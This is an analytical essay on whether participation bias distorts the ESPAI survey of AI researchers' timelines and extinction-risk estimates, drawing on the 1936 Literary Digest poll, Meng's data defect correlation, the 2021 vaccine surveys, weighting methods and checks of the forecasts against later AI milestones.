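A response ratio of 1.5 thus moves the date by two and a half years, even though the two halves disagree by 25. The example also makes the link between opinion and replying as tight as it can be, with nothing but a person's forecast affecting the chance of a reply. We can see this by splitting the covariance into its parts:

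bias = correlation × (spread of reply rates / average reply rate) × spread of answers

where "spread" is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average. In the example this is −1 × (3 / 15) × 12.5. If workload and seniority caused most of the same spread in reply rates, and the correlation with forecasts was only −0.2, the bias would shrink to half a year.

The formula does not apply directly to ESPAI's 2047, which comes from averaged probability curves. An average of the dates themselves would be useless, because some respondents answered "never", which the organisers entered as 100 million years. But the formula does apply to the average probability for any one year. Suppose that half of the respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 75% and half at 25%, and that the first group were 1.5 times as likely to reply. They would be only 40% of everyone asked, and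 the average probability by 2047 would be

0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 25 = 45%

The published forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, an average of 2 percentage points a year. At that rate, making up the missing 5 points would take two and a half years, or longer if the curve is flattening by then.

Selection this strong is also an unlikely explanation for the HLMI date moving 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Suppose that opinions never changed, that half of researchers expected HLMI in 2035 and half in 2085, and that the 2022 survey correctly measured the average as 2060. For the 2023 average to be 2047, the early half would have had to supply 76% of the replies, responding at 3.2 times the rate of the late half. AI researchers' reply patterns could have shifted somewhat after ChatGPT came out, but a change from no selection to more than Christiano's threefold case in a year is hard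 to believe.

### Why more replies would not help

ESPAI's 2023 round had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 round, and people often cite its size as a reason to trust it. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out when size helps. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from the covariance formula but replaces each person's chance of replying with what actually happened: 1 if the survey has the person's answer and 0 if it doesn't. If *f* is the fraction of the population whose answers the survey has, the average of these ones and zeros is *f* and their standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations and dividing by *f* gives

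error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and ρ, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey includes it. The formula is exact for any simple average, however the answers were collected, as long as people answered truthfully.

The number of replies appears only through *f*, the fraction of the population covered. Large polls can still be accurate when the pollster selects people at random and they all reply, because random selection keeps ρ close to zero. It is then typically about one divided by the square root of the population in size, or 0.00015 for the 45.6 million voters of 1936. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, nothing keeps ρ that small.

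Meng mentions the Digest only as a possible case to study, but its figures are easy to put into the formula. The magazine had answers from about 5% of voters and underestimated Roosevelt's two-party share by 19.6 points, so ρ was about −0.09. That is larger than it sounds. It was about 600 times what random selection would typically produce, and ρ would have reached only about −0.30 even if every reply had been for Landon.

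Meng also converts such errors into an *effective sample size*, the size of a random sample that would typically be just as far off. The typical squared error of a random sample is σ² divided by its size, so for the Digest the effective size was

(0.625 × 0.375) / 0.196² = 6.1

The 2.3 million replies were about as accurate as a random sample of six voters. Six random voters would have had a Landon majority only about one time in seven, so the comparison is generous to the magazine in that respect. Some of the error came from the mailing list. If we use Lusinchi's estimate and count only the 13.7 points due to participation, the replies were as accurate as a random sample of 13 people from the list.

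Much weaker selection does nearly as much harm. Using a large survey of the 2016 presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for supporters of Donald Trump. He calculated that, with this ρ, combined polls covering 1% of eligible voters would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400. That 1% is about 2.3 million people, coincidentally about as many as answered the Digest poll. At that sample size, a ρ of −0.005 corresponds to a response ratio of only 1.1, with Trump's opponents slightly more likely to respond than his supporters.

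A ratio of 1.1 in ESPAI would turn a true 36% into the published 38%, and the 2,704 answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The same ratio would reduce the Digest poll to about the same accuracy, even though it was more than 800 times larger. At a ratio of 1.5, ESPAI's answers on this question would be about as accurate as a random sample of 25.

More answers made ESPAI more precise. The margin of error for the share giving at least 10% fell from about 4 points in 2022, with 559 answers, to under 2 points in 2023. But a ratio of 1.5 would have added about 9 points to the share in either year, so the true share would have been further outside the stated margin in 2023. Meng describes this problem, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

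Raising the response rate reduces the error slowly. For a given ρ and σ, the error is proportional to Meng's middle term, which is 2.4 when 15% of people answer, 1.5 when 30% do and 0.1 when 99% do. Doubling ESPAI's response rate would thus cut the error by about a third, and only if the extra respondents left ρ unchanged. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) describes why this feels wrong. A survey of 99% of a population must be nearly right even if the selection was somewhat biased, so it is natural to think that going part of the way to 99% brings most of the benefit.

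### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Professional surveys have made the Digest's mistake more recently. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, compared three online surveys that asked American adults between January and May 2021 whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccination. It checked the answers against the count of first doses kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

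| Survey | Answers | Overestimate by May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook, of Facebook users | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Household Pulse, by the US Census Bureau | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos, of a recruited panel | About 1,000 per round | 4 points |

The CDC's count was imperfect, but a 5% error in it would change each figure in the last column by about 3 points, which would still leave both large surveys far off. The smallest survey's 95% margin of error included the CDC figure in 10 of its 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's margins were too narrow to see on a graph and did not include the CDC figure.

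In April, when about half of American adults had received a first dose, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. An effective size of 10 means an error of roughly 16 points, so the survey would show 66% when the true figure was 50%. By the odds identity, vaccinated people were then about 1.9 times as likely as unvaccinated people to be among the respondents. This ratio is close to the Digest's, but it combines participation bias with coverage error and any false answers.

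Being small does not make a survey accurate. Of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined, two also missed the CDC figure. They credit the Axios–Ipsos result to careful recruitment. Ipsos recruits its panel through a random sample of postal addresses and gives tablets and internet access to members without a home connection. When the researchers reweighted one round of that survey using only age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at about the same time. The difference therefore came mostly from who was in each sample rather than from the weighting.

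The bias also distorted comparisons over time, which Christiano expected to be safer than the absolute numbers. Both large surveys were only a few points too high in January and then drifted further from the truth, so they exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. This can happen even if each group's response rate stays the same. If vaccinated people are always 1.9 times as likely to respond, a true 10% shows up as 17%, and a true 50% as 66%. ESPAI's trends could be distorted in the same way, because a constant response ratio overstates a view by more points as it spreads from a small minority towards half the field.

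Bradley and colleagues could calculate ρ because the CDC had counted the vaccine doses. As Meng points out, nobody can estimate ρ from a survey's answers alone, because the data include only people who replied. No agency records what AI researchers believe, so finding ESPAI's ratio would require answers from people who didn't respond to the survey.

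## Would full participation make the forecasts accurate?

If every researcher AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 had replied, the survey would have described those researchers' views almost perfectly. It could still have been a poor guide to when machines will match people or how badly that could end. The Digest's editors did not face this problem, because the people they were polling went on to decide the election.

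The vote count showed within days how wrong the Digest poll was, both as a description of voters and as a forecast. Nobody has counted the opinions of all AI researchers, so we can't check ESPAI's description of them in the same way. We can check its forecasts, but only as events unfold, and some may never be checkable.

### The same question in two formats

AI Impacts randomly assigned different versions of many questions, so a large gap between the groups' answers must come from the question and not from who replied.

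Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues report that the first format gave a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years away, and the second gave a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The second format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate.

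*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers, so the effect of question format can be compared with that of participation bias. In the first format, at least half the respondents gave at least a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. In the second, the median chance for the same period was 30%, and judging by the spread of answers, only about a third of respondents gave 50% or more. Going from a third to a half doubles the odds, so to change the result as much as the format did, worried or hopeful researchers would have to be about twice as likely to reply as everyone else, which is selection on the scale of the Digest's.

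The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is larger still, and Grace and colleagues cannot explain it. They point out that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the other question, people forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then did the same for a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation look harder.

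In a third approach, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that pace in a straight line gave a median of 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This is some reason to prefer the earlier date, but one area of AI can reach human-level performance long before machines can do everything.

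Question format may affect estimates of extinction risk even more. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, the median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when participants answered in the form "1 in X" after reading about the odds of rare events, including death by lightning (1 in 300,000). The participants were college graduates, not AI researchers.

AI Impacts replies that the effect has turned up only once and that rounding would produce answers of 0% or 1%. It adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all those answers also stood for minuscule risks. Even if the effect is real, it argues, the lower numbers need not be better. It also notes that people who have thought a lot about the subject give slightly higher figures than the rest, though they have presumably met other small probabilities.

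These are good arguments against the idea that researchers were rounding up a tiny number, but weaker ones against the possibility that people have no settled number until they are asked for one. Karger's participants also gave a median of 5% when they answered in percentages, so they were not rounding to 0% or 1%. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than the public, and their answers may depend less on the question format, but nobody has tried the "1 in X" format on them.

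### Turning the answers into one date

Even with a reply from everyone, AI Impacts would have to combine thousands of answers into a forecast. It usually takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski prefers the median, which can differ a lot from the mean when opinions are lopsided. Suppose five people put the chance of full automation by some early year at 0%, 1%, 4%, 15% and 80%. The mean is 20% and the median is 4%. If they put the chance by a much later year at 20%, 85%, 96%, 99% and 100%, the mean is 80% and the median is 96%. The median therefore starts lower, rises faster and makes the group look more certain.

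He also treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, giving each equal weight. The table compares his results with those from the published method.

| Answers used | How combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, pooled | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

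His recalculated 50% date for occupations is six years earlier than the published 2116. The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling the two questions, since switching from mean to median hardly changes the 50% date for either question alone. The switch matters much more at the ends of the distribution, where it helps move the 80% date for occupations from the 29th century to an earlier date. He also replaced the smooth curves that AI Impacts fits to each person's three answers. Some of those curves missed one of the answers badly, but replacing them made little difference to the combined results.

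Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice and moderate confidence in pooling. His case for pooling rests partly on how people use the results. He checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the full automation date, so readers who see a single date nearly always see the earlier one. The HLMI date of 2047 is 26 years earlier than the pooled date of 2073, a gap about ten times the shift that a response ratio of 1.5 produced in the worked example above.

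But pooling doesn't show which question researchers answered more sensibly, and an average of two incompatible answers may be further from the truth than one of them. His estimate of the disagreement is more informative. A quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. They can't all be good forecasters, regardless of who responded.

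### The 2016 forecasts

The 2016 survey has the longest record. It asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, and Levermore (2023) checked the median forecasts six and a half years later. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year of choosing to, so he looked at the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed another year for the work. The forecasts implied that about nine milestones would have been met, and he judged that ten had. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which also looked back at the 2016 survey, concluded that the experts had got the pace "just right".

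The forecasts had errors in both directions, which the total doesn't show. In Levermore's table, respondents had given eight milestones at least a 50% chance of happening by then, but only four had happened. Of the 24 they had given a lower chance, six had happened. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 for a milestone met and 0 for one missed. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, or 1.5 times as near. But someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 would happen, and gave each one a 31% chance, would also have scored

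0.31 × 0.69 = 0.21

So the researchers judged the overall pace well but were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Levermore rounded many of their probabilities down, which made their score somewhat worse. His verdicts also involve judgement. He decided that AI could not yet write a good high school essay in February 2023, whereas Asterisk wrote that AI had started writing such essays the year before.

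### The 2023 forecasts and the proofs of 2026

The 2023 survey is harder to score because few of its forecast dates have arrived. For all but six of its 39 tasks, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of success by 2033. The six with later 50% dates included replicating a machine learning paper (2035), wiring a new house (2040) and writing a machine learning paper good enough for a leading conference (2042). A check in December 2026 can identify forecasts that were too late, because AI may already have done a task with a 50% date of 2040, but it can identify hardly any that were too early.

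Mathematics provides the clearest cases. The table sets three milestones against the events that come closest to meeting them.

| Milestone | 50% chance by | What the definition requires | Closest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition, for university students | 2033 or earlier | Matching the best human entrants | Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school contest, in July 2025 |
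| Theorems publishable in top journals | 2045 | Proving them "routinely and autonomously", and choosing which to prove | Proofs in 2026 of famous problems that people had posed |
| A long-unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Solving one from a list "without more input from humans" | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers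 the next day and found every step valid.

The result satisfies every part of the milestone except the last. In Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the work, starting with an easier version of the setting and then moving to another in which he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. His steering is more input than a list of problems, so the Riemann proof does not meet a strict reading of the definition.

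It may also not have been the first case. Williams notes that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, in September. That solution met the milestone if OpenAI's models worked from the problem statement alone. It did not if mathematicians steered them, which is why Alpöge's solution with Claude doesn't meet it.

But the survey asked what would be feasible, and a lab could meet that standard without having done it yet. After two Millennium problems in three months, it seems likely that a leading lab could, within a year of trying, get a model to solve one such problem with nobody guiding it. The year 2050 was a good central estimate only if the step from guided to unguided work takes about another 25 years.

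One early arrival does not refute a forecast, because a 50% date allows for earlier ones. In 2016 the median respondent gave the theorem-proving milestone a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance only by 2066, so even a full success this year would have been surprising but consistent with the forecast. Respondents' failure to revise their view when AI sped up is more telling. Between 2022 and 2023 the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but when Grace and colleagues compared answers in the years-until format, they found no change for theorem-proving, with a margin of about seven years either way.

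The 2023 dates do not fit together well in any case. Respondents expected HLMI, which can do every task better than people, in 2047, three years before they expected AI to solve a long-unsolved math problem. That order is strange, even allowing that different people answered the two questions and that a machine better than every mathematician could still need time to solve such a problem.

### Enthusiasts would have made the dates too early

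The forecast dates for mathematics were too late. If researchers who expect rapid progress were more likely to reply, their replies would have made the dates earlier, so this bias cannot explain the error and may have hidden part of it. In that case, full participation would have moved the forecast for unsolved problems beyond 2050, making it more representative of researchers' opinions but less accurate.

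Too many replies from doubters would have made the forecasts too late, which matches the direction of the error. The only known imbalance of that kind is the low response rate in Asia, and correcting it moves the HLMI date by less than a year. The 2016 results are also evidence against any explanation based on who replied. General enthusiasm or doubt about AI should shift all the dates in the same direction, but those respondents gave dates that were too late for text and code and too early for games and robots.

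Forecasters recruited by another route also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Four were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would reach gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. These forecasters also chose to take part, but in a long tournament rather than a short paid survey. A shared failure to foresee how fast AI would improve explains both sets of errors better than a difference between the people who answered ESPAI's email and those who didn't.

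The tournament also tested Grace and colleagues' hope that a large group's average can be accurate even when its members are not. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### No such test for extinction

Researchers' estimates of a 5% chance of extinction cannot be scored in this way. Most of ESPAI's questions about extinction have no deadline, so humanity's continued survival can never prove an answer too high. The exception covers the next 100 years and will resolve by 2123, but if humanity goes extinct before then, nobody will be left to score the answers.

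The years since the survey provide little evidence about whether its extinction forecasts are accurate. Suppose one researcher gives extinction a 5% chance over the century, spread evenly, and another gives it no chance. The first would have given humanity a 99.85% chance of surviving the three years since the survey, and the second 100%, so our survival barely helps us choose between them. Even surviving the whole century would have a 95% chance on the first view. Rain forecasters can make hundreds of 5% forecasts and check whether it rains about 5% of the time, but extinction forecasts can't be checked this way because humanity has only one future.

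The remaining option is to see who forecasts well on questions that do resolve, and to trust those people more on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with the tournament's participants and found almost no correlation between their accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The researchers' mistakes about mathematics therefore give no reason to move their 5% in either direction.

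## What weighting can and cannot correct

Survey organisers can try to describe the opinions of the people they surveyed, even if those people are poor forecasters. When pollsters know their respondents are an unusual group, they usually give some replies more weight than others before publishing. The Digest's editors declined to do this, and AI Impacts counts every ESPAI reply equally. Whether weighting would help depends on what the organisers know about the people who did not reply, and on how closely that information correlates with their opinions.

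### Three methods and one condition

*Post-stratification* starts by dividing the population into groups, called cells, such as academics who studied in Asia. The pollster works out the average answer in each cell, then averages the cells according to their size in the population instead of their size in the sample. If N is the number of people in a cell and y is the average answer there,

estimate = sum of (N × y) over all cells / sum of N over all cells

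Weighting each combination of variables requires knowing how many people in the population fall into it. *Raking* needs only the totals for each variable. Suppose that 40 of 100 respondents studied in Asia and 20 work in industry, with 10 people in both groups. Among everyone asked to take the survey, 46% studied in Asia and 30% work in industry. The pollster multiplies the weights of the Asian group by 46/40 and everyone else's by 54/60, which corrects the regions but leaves industry at 20.5%. Scaling industry up to 30% then pushes Asia to 47.2%, so the pollster corrects the regions again and keeps alternating until both percentages match the true figures.

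*Response-propensity weighting* uses records on people who did and didn't reply. The pollster fits a model that predicts each person's chance of replying, and weights each reply by one divided by that chance. If 10% of industry researchers reply, each of their replies stands for ten people. AI Impacts could use this method because it has looked up the careers of a sample of non-respondents.

All three methods assume that, among people who are alike on the weighting variables, whether someone replies is unrelated to their answer. If worried researchers in every region were 1.5 times as likely to reply as unworried ones in the same region, weighting by region would leave that ratio unchanged.

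### The 1936 ballots, reweighted

The Digest had no record of its respondents' age or income, but the postcard asked how they had voted in 1932. In 2017, the survey statisticians Sharon Lohr and Michael Brick used those answers to reweight the poll. Runestone Academy's worked exercise on their method implies the following counts.

| Reported vote in 1932 | For Landon in 1936 | For Roosevelt in 1936 | Weight |
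|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 920,225 | 142,942 | 0.782 |
| Democratic | 250,059 | 714,194 | 1.197 |
| Socialist or other | 6,454 | 19,142 | 2.228 |
| Did not vote or did not say | 116,931 | 96,619 | 0.871 for Landon, 1.1275 for Roosevelt |

Each of the first three weights is a group's true share of the 1932 vote divided by its share among respondents who named a candidate. For Republicans this is 39.65 / 50.70 = 0.782. Lohr and Brick had to estimate the weights in the bottom row because no election result covers people who didn't vote.

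After weighting, Landon has about 1,133,000 votes and Roosevelt 1,118,000, so Roosevelt's two-party share rises from 42.9% to 49.7%. (Chance and colleagues print shares of 50.4% for Landon and 50.0% for Roosevelt, which can't both be right.) When Lohr and Brick applied the method state by state, Roosevelt won 26 states and 276 of the 531 electoral votes, up from 16 and 161. The weighted poll therefore predicts the right winner, even though Landon is slightly ahead in the popular vote.

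Some New York Times readers wanted to correct the poll before the election. On 16 October 1936 the newspaper printed a letter from F. F. Levy suggesting a method. On 28 October it printed one from F. Franklin, under a headline saying that the returns showed a Roosevelt lead if examined differently. Three days later another reader, who signed as "Amateur Statistician", criticised Franklin's mathematics.

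Weighting removed only about a third of the Digest poll's error. Roosevelt won 62.5% of the two-party vote, and the weighted poll was still 12.8 points too low. *The Xbox before its time* (2021), a blog post about Lohr and Brick's result, is therefore generous to the method when it argues that teachers should use the poll as a positive example of statistical adjustment.

In the table, 26% of respondents who had voted Democratic in 1932 and now chose one of the two main candidates had switched to Landon, while only 13% of the former Republicans had switched to Roosevelt. If those rates had been typical of all voters, Roosevelt's share would have dropped from 59% in 1932 to about 49%, but it rose. Roosevelt's 1932 voters who had turned against him must therefore have been much more likely to appear in the returns than those who had stayed loyal. Weighting by 1932 vote cannot correct this, because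 it gives both groups the same weight.

The opposite assumption does far better. Suppose that a person's chance of being in the returns depended on their choice in 1936 and not on their vote in 1932. Each candidate's ballots would then be a fair sample of that candidate's supporters, and only the mix of the two would be wrong. Among respondents who had voted for a main candidate in 1932, Hoover had been the choice of 78.6% of Landon's supporters and 16.7% of Roosevelt's. Hoover's true two-party share was 40.9%. If *x* is Landon's share in 1936,

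78.6*x* + 16.7(1 − *x*) = 40.9

which gives *x* = 0.39 and puts Roosevelt at 61%, within two points of the result. Some of this accuracy may be luck, because the equation ignores people who misreported their 1932 vote and the millions who voted in 1936 but not in 1932. But the two calculations use the same postcards and differ by 11 points, and before the election nobody could have told from the postcards which assumption was closer to the truth.

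### The Xbox poll

The best-known success of weighting started from a much stranger sample than the Digest's. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used a poll that ran on Microsoft's Xbox games console for the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign. Anyone who found it could answer once a day, and 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews. Men were 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 were 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The unweighted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

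Before their first interview, respondents gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Wang and colleagues used every combination of these as a cell, which made 176,256 cells, averaging about two respondents each. Averages from so few people would be almost worthless, so they used *multilevel regression*, a model that estimates each cell partly from similar cells with more data. They then weighted the cells using 2008 exit polls of 101,638 people. The day before the election, their estimate of Obama's share was off by 0.6 points. The average error for individual states was 2.5 points.

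*Forecasting with non-representative polls*, in Campaigns & Elections, credits the enormous sample and the repeated interviews. Both helped, but the Digest had a bigger sample, and the choice of weighting variables probably mattered more. Party, ideology and past vote predict a person's vote very well, so among people who matched on all three, supporters of the two candidates could not differ much in their willingness to respond. Gelman, who worked on the study, attributes much of the swing in election polls to changes in which party's supporters are more willing to respond, and weighting by party removes much of that effect.

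*Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (Metrick and Wang, 2026) shows what can happen without those variables. It also used multilevel regression and post-stratification, applied to the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of American voters. The model included age, sex, race, education, region and the previous election result in each person's area, but not the person's own party or past vote. Its estimates of the Republican share in each congressional district in 2020 and 2024 were on average 16 to 18 points too low before further correction, nearly as large an error as the Digest's.

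Weighting by past vote worked well for the 2012 Xbox poll and poorly for the 1936 Literary Digest poll, so weighting by a strong predictor isn't always enough. Roosevelt's former voters were divided over the New Deal, and the disappointed ones had a reason to send in a postcard. Having an Xbox and some spare time has little to do with whether someone has lost faith in a president. This explanation is plausible but untested, and only the election result could show that the Xbox respondents were nearly representative of the groups they were weighted to match. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), which one of the Xbox researchers co-wrote, concedes that the Xbox poll's margins of error have no clear statistical meaning, because opt-in sampling has no theory behind it.

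### Why demographic weights barely move ESPAI

Where researchers took their first degree is the best demographic predictor of their HLMI forecasts that AI Impacts has found. In the 2023 data of Grace and colleagues, 624 of the 1,609 people who answered the HLMI question and gave a region had studied in Asia, or 38.8%. People in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, so their share of everyone asked was roughly

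38.8 / 0.84 = 46.2%

Post-stratification would give each of their answers a weight of 1.19 and everyone else's a weight of 0.88. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the rest, so the forecast moves earlier by

(0.462 − 0.388) × 11 = 0.8 years

This figure is rough because it mixes where people live with where they studied, and because AI Impacts estimated the reply rate from samples of a few hundred people. The averaged probability curves behind the published date also don't shift in exact proportion to the weights. Still, the correct adjustment would have to be several times larger than this one to make much difference to a date 24 years away.

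For any grouping, weighting changes an average by the change in a group's share multiplied by the difference between that group's average answer and everyone else's. The table applies this to the Digest and to two ESPAI variables. The bottom row assumes that a quarter of ESPAI's respondents had over 1,000 citations.

| Weighting variable | Change in the group's share | Difference in answers | Effect of weighting |
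|---|---|---|---|
| Voted Republican in 1932 | 11 points | 61 points in support for Roosevelt | 6.7 points |
| Studied in Asia | 7 points | 11 years in the HLMI date | 0.8 years |
| Over 1,000 citations | 11 points | 1.6 points in the share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 5% | 0.2 points |

Highly cited researchers are as badly underrepresented in ESPAI as Republicans were overrepresented in the Digest poll, but correcting this by weighting changes almost nothing in the results, because they answer like everyone else. The same is true of industry researchers. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), an overview of adjustment methods, lists variables strongly related to the outcome as a main requirement for adjustment to work, and ESPAI's demographic variables are not strongly related to respondents' answers.

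Weighting may hardly change a result because the sample was already representative, or because the weighting variables are unrelated to the answers. ESPAI's weighting variables are weak, so the stability of its results under weighting provides little evidence about whether worried people were more likely to reply.

### What could play the part of the 1932 vote

A useful weighting variable must predict opinions about AI risk, and the organisers must know its value for each person who did not reply, or at least its total among everyone asked. The amount of thought respondents had given to the social impacts of advanced AI does predict their opinions, but nobody knows how much thought the non-respondents had given to them.

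Two widely signed letters appeared in the months before the 2023 survey, one calling for a pause in large AI experiments and one about the risk of extinction. Anyone can compare the signatories with ESPAI's list to see which respondents and non-respondents signed. Signing probably predicts worry well, but most worried researchers presumably signed neither letter, so the lack of a signature is very weak evidence about a researcher's views.

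Suppose that 9% of the worried respondents and 1% of the others had signed, which makes about 4% of all respondents, while the public lists show that only 3% of everyone asked had signed. Here "worried" means giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, as 38% of respondents did. Post-stratification would lower that share only to 37.5%. But if replying depended on worry itself and not on signing, the calculation that worked for the Digest gives

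9*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 3

and a share of 25%. With such a weak predictor, the assumption matters far more than the data. The second answer is also unreliable, because people keen enough to sign a letter may be keener than other worried people to fill in a survey.

Signatures would be more useful as a test. AI Impacts could compare the reply rates of signers and non-signers on its list. If signers were no more likely to reply, that would be good evidence against the idea that worried people were especially keen to take the survey, although it would not show whether sceptics stayed away. The comparison doesn't require anyone's answers, so it raises few privacy concerns. To use signatures as weights, the organisers could ask respondents at the end of the questionnaire whether they had signed, as the Digest asked how people had voted in 1932. This would avoid linking names to answers.

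Everyone on ESPAI's list has published a paper, so responses could be weighted by publication topic. A researcher who writes about AI safety is probably more worried than one who writes about image compression, and someone who works on robots may expect HLMI later than someone who works on language models. Nobody has published a test of either guess on ESPAI's respondents. Safety specialists are also too few to shift the totals much. Weighting by topic would help more if topics predicted differences in opinion among the rest of the field, but that looks doubtful because authors from the different conferences gave nearly identical HLMI dates.

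The papers are public, but AI Impacts would have to match them to individual answers, as it did with citation counts. It told recipients that it would anonymise the results, but a published dataset with each respondent's topic, region and seniority could identify people in small specialities. AI Impacts would therefore have to use broad categories or keep the matched data private.

A researcher's answer in the 2022 survey is probably the best predictor of their answer in 2023, just as a person's 1932 vote was for their 1936 vote. Grace and colleagues note that many researchers have taken earlier rounds of the survey, and AI Impacts has since added the 1,580 responses of the 2024 round. But the 1932 election result showed how the whole country had voted, whereas the 2022 survey covers only the 17% who replied. Weighting the 2023 respondents to match that group would reproduce any bias in the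 2022 round.

The organisers could still use earlier answers to measure the response ratio, by checking whether people who were worried in 2022 were more likely to reply when invited again. Suppose they reinvited 300 earlier respondents, half of them worried, and 55% of the worried half and 45% of the others replied. The ratio would be 1.22, with a 95% interval from about 0.97 to 1.54, which is too wide to distinguish no selection from the top of the plausible range. Pooling several rounds would narrow the interval. The result would apply only to people willing to take the survey at least once, so it would miss the strongest objectors. This is the worst of the three options for privacy, because the organisers would need to keep a key linking each person's answers over several years, and they should ask permission first.

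None of the three is as good for weighting as the 1932 vote, which had a known national total and was strongly linked to people's answers. Signatures come closest to having a known total, and earlier answers have the strongest link to current ones.

### Allowing for what weighting leaves

When no variable is good enough, analysts can run a *sensitivity analysis*, in which they divide the weighted odds by a range of assumed response ratios, as in the earlier calculations for ESPAI, and see how the result changes.

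In elections, analysts can estimate the ratio from an earlier result. Metrick and Wang chose a correction that made their 2020 estimates fit that year's results, then applied it unchanged to 2024. Their 95% ranges contained the actual result in 98.2% of the 436 districts, although the estimates understated the Republicans by 1.6 points on average. The method depends on selection staying much the same from one election to the next, and it would have failed in 1936. When Chance and colleagues corrected the Digest's state figures by its 1932 errors, Roosevelt gained a net 35 electoral votes, but Landon still had a majority.

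AI researchers' opinions never come to a vote, so an analyst of ESPAI has to choose a range of ratios by judgement. Other surveys give some idea of how much imbalance weighting tends to leave. In the table, the ratio is how many times more likely one candidate's supporters were than the other's to be among the respondents, including any effect of the sampling frame. The share removed is calculated from the logarithms of the ratios, so a fall from 4 to 2 counts as removing half. The figures for both later surveys come from Metrick and Wang.

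| Survey | Ratio before weighting | Ratio after weighting | Share removed | ESPAI's 38% at the remaining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary Digest, 1936, weighted by 1932 vote | 2.2 | 1.7 | 34% | 27% |
| Cooperative Election Study, 2020, with its own weights | 1.7 | 1.2 | 62% | 34% |
| CBS telephone polls, 1988 | 1.15 | 1.06 | 56% | 37% |

These are surveys of voters, so they don't measure ESPAI's ratio. But they suggest that even weights built on good information often leave a third or more of the selection uncorrected, and ESPAI's demographic weights would probably leave nearly all of it. Weighting should therefore not narrow the plausible range of 1 to 1.5 for worried researchers.

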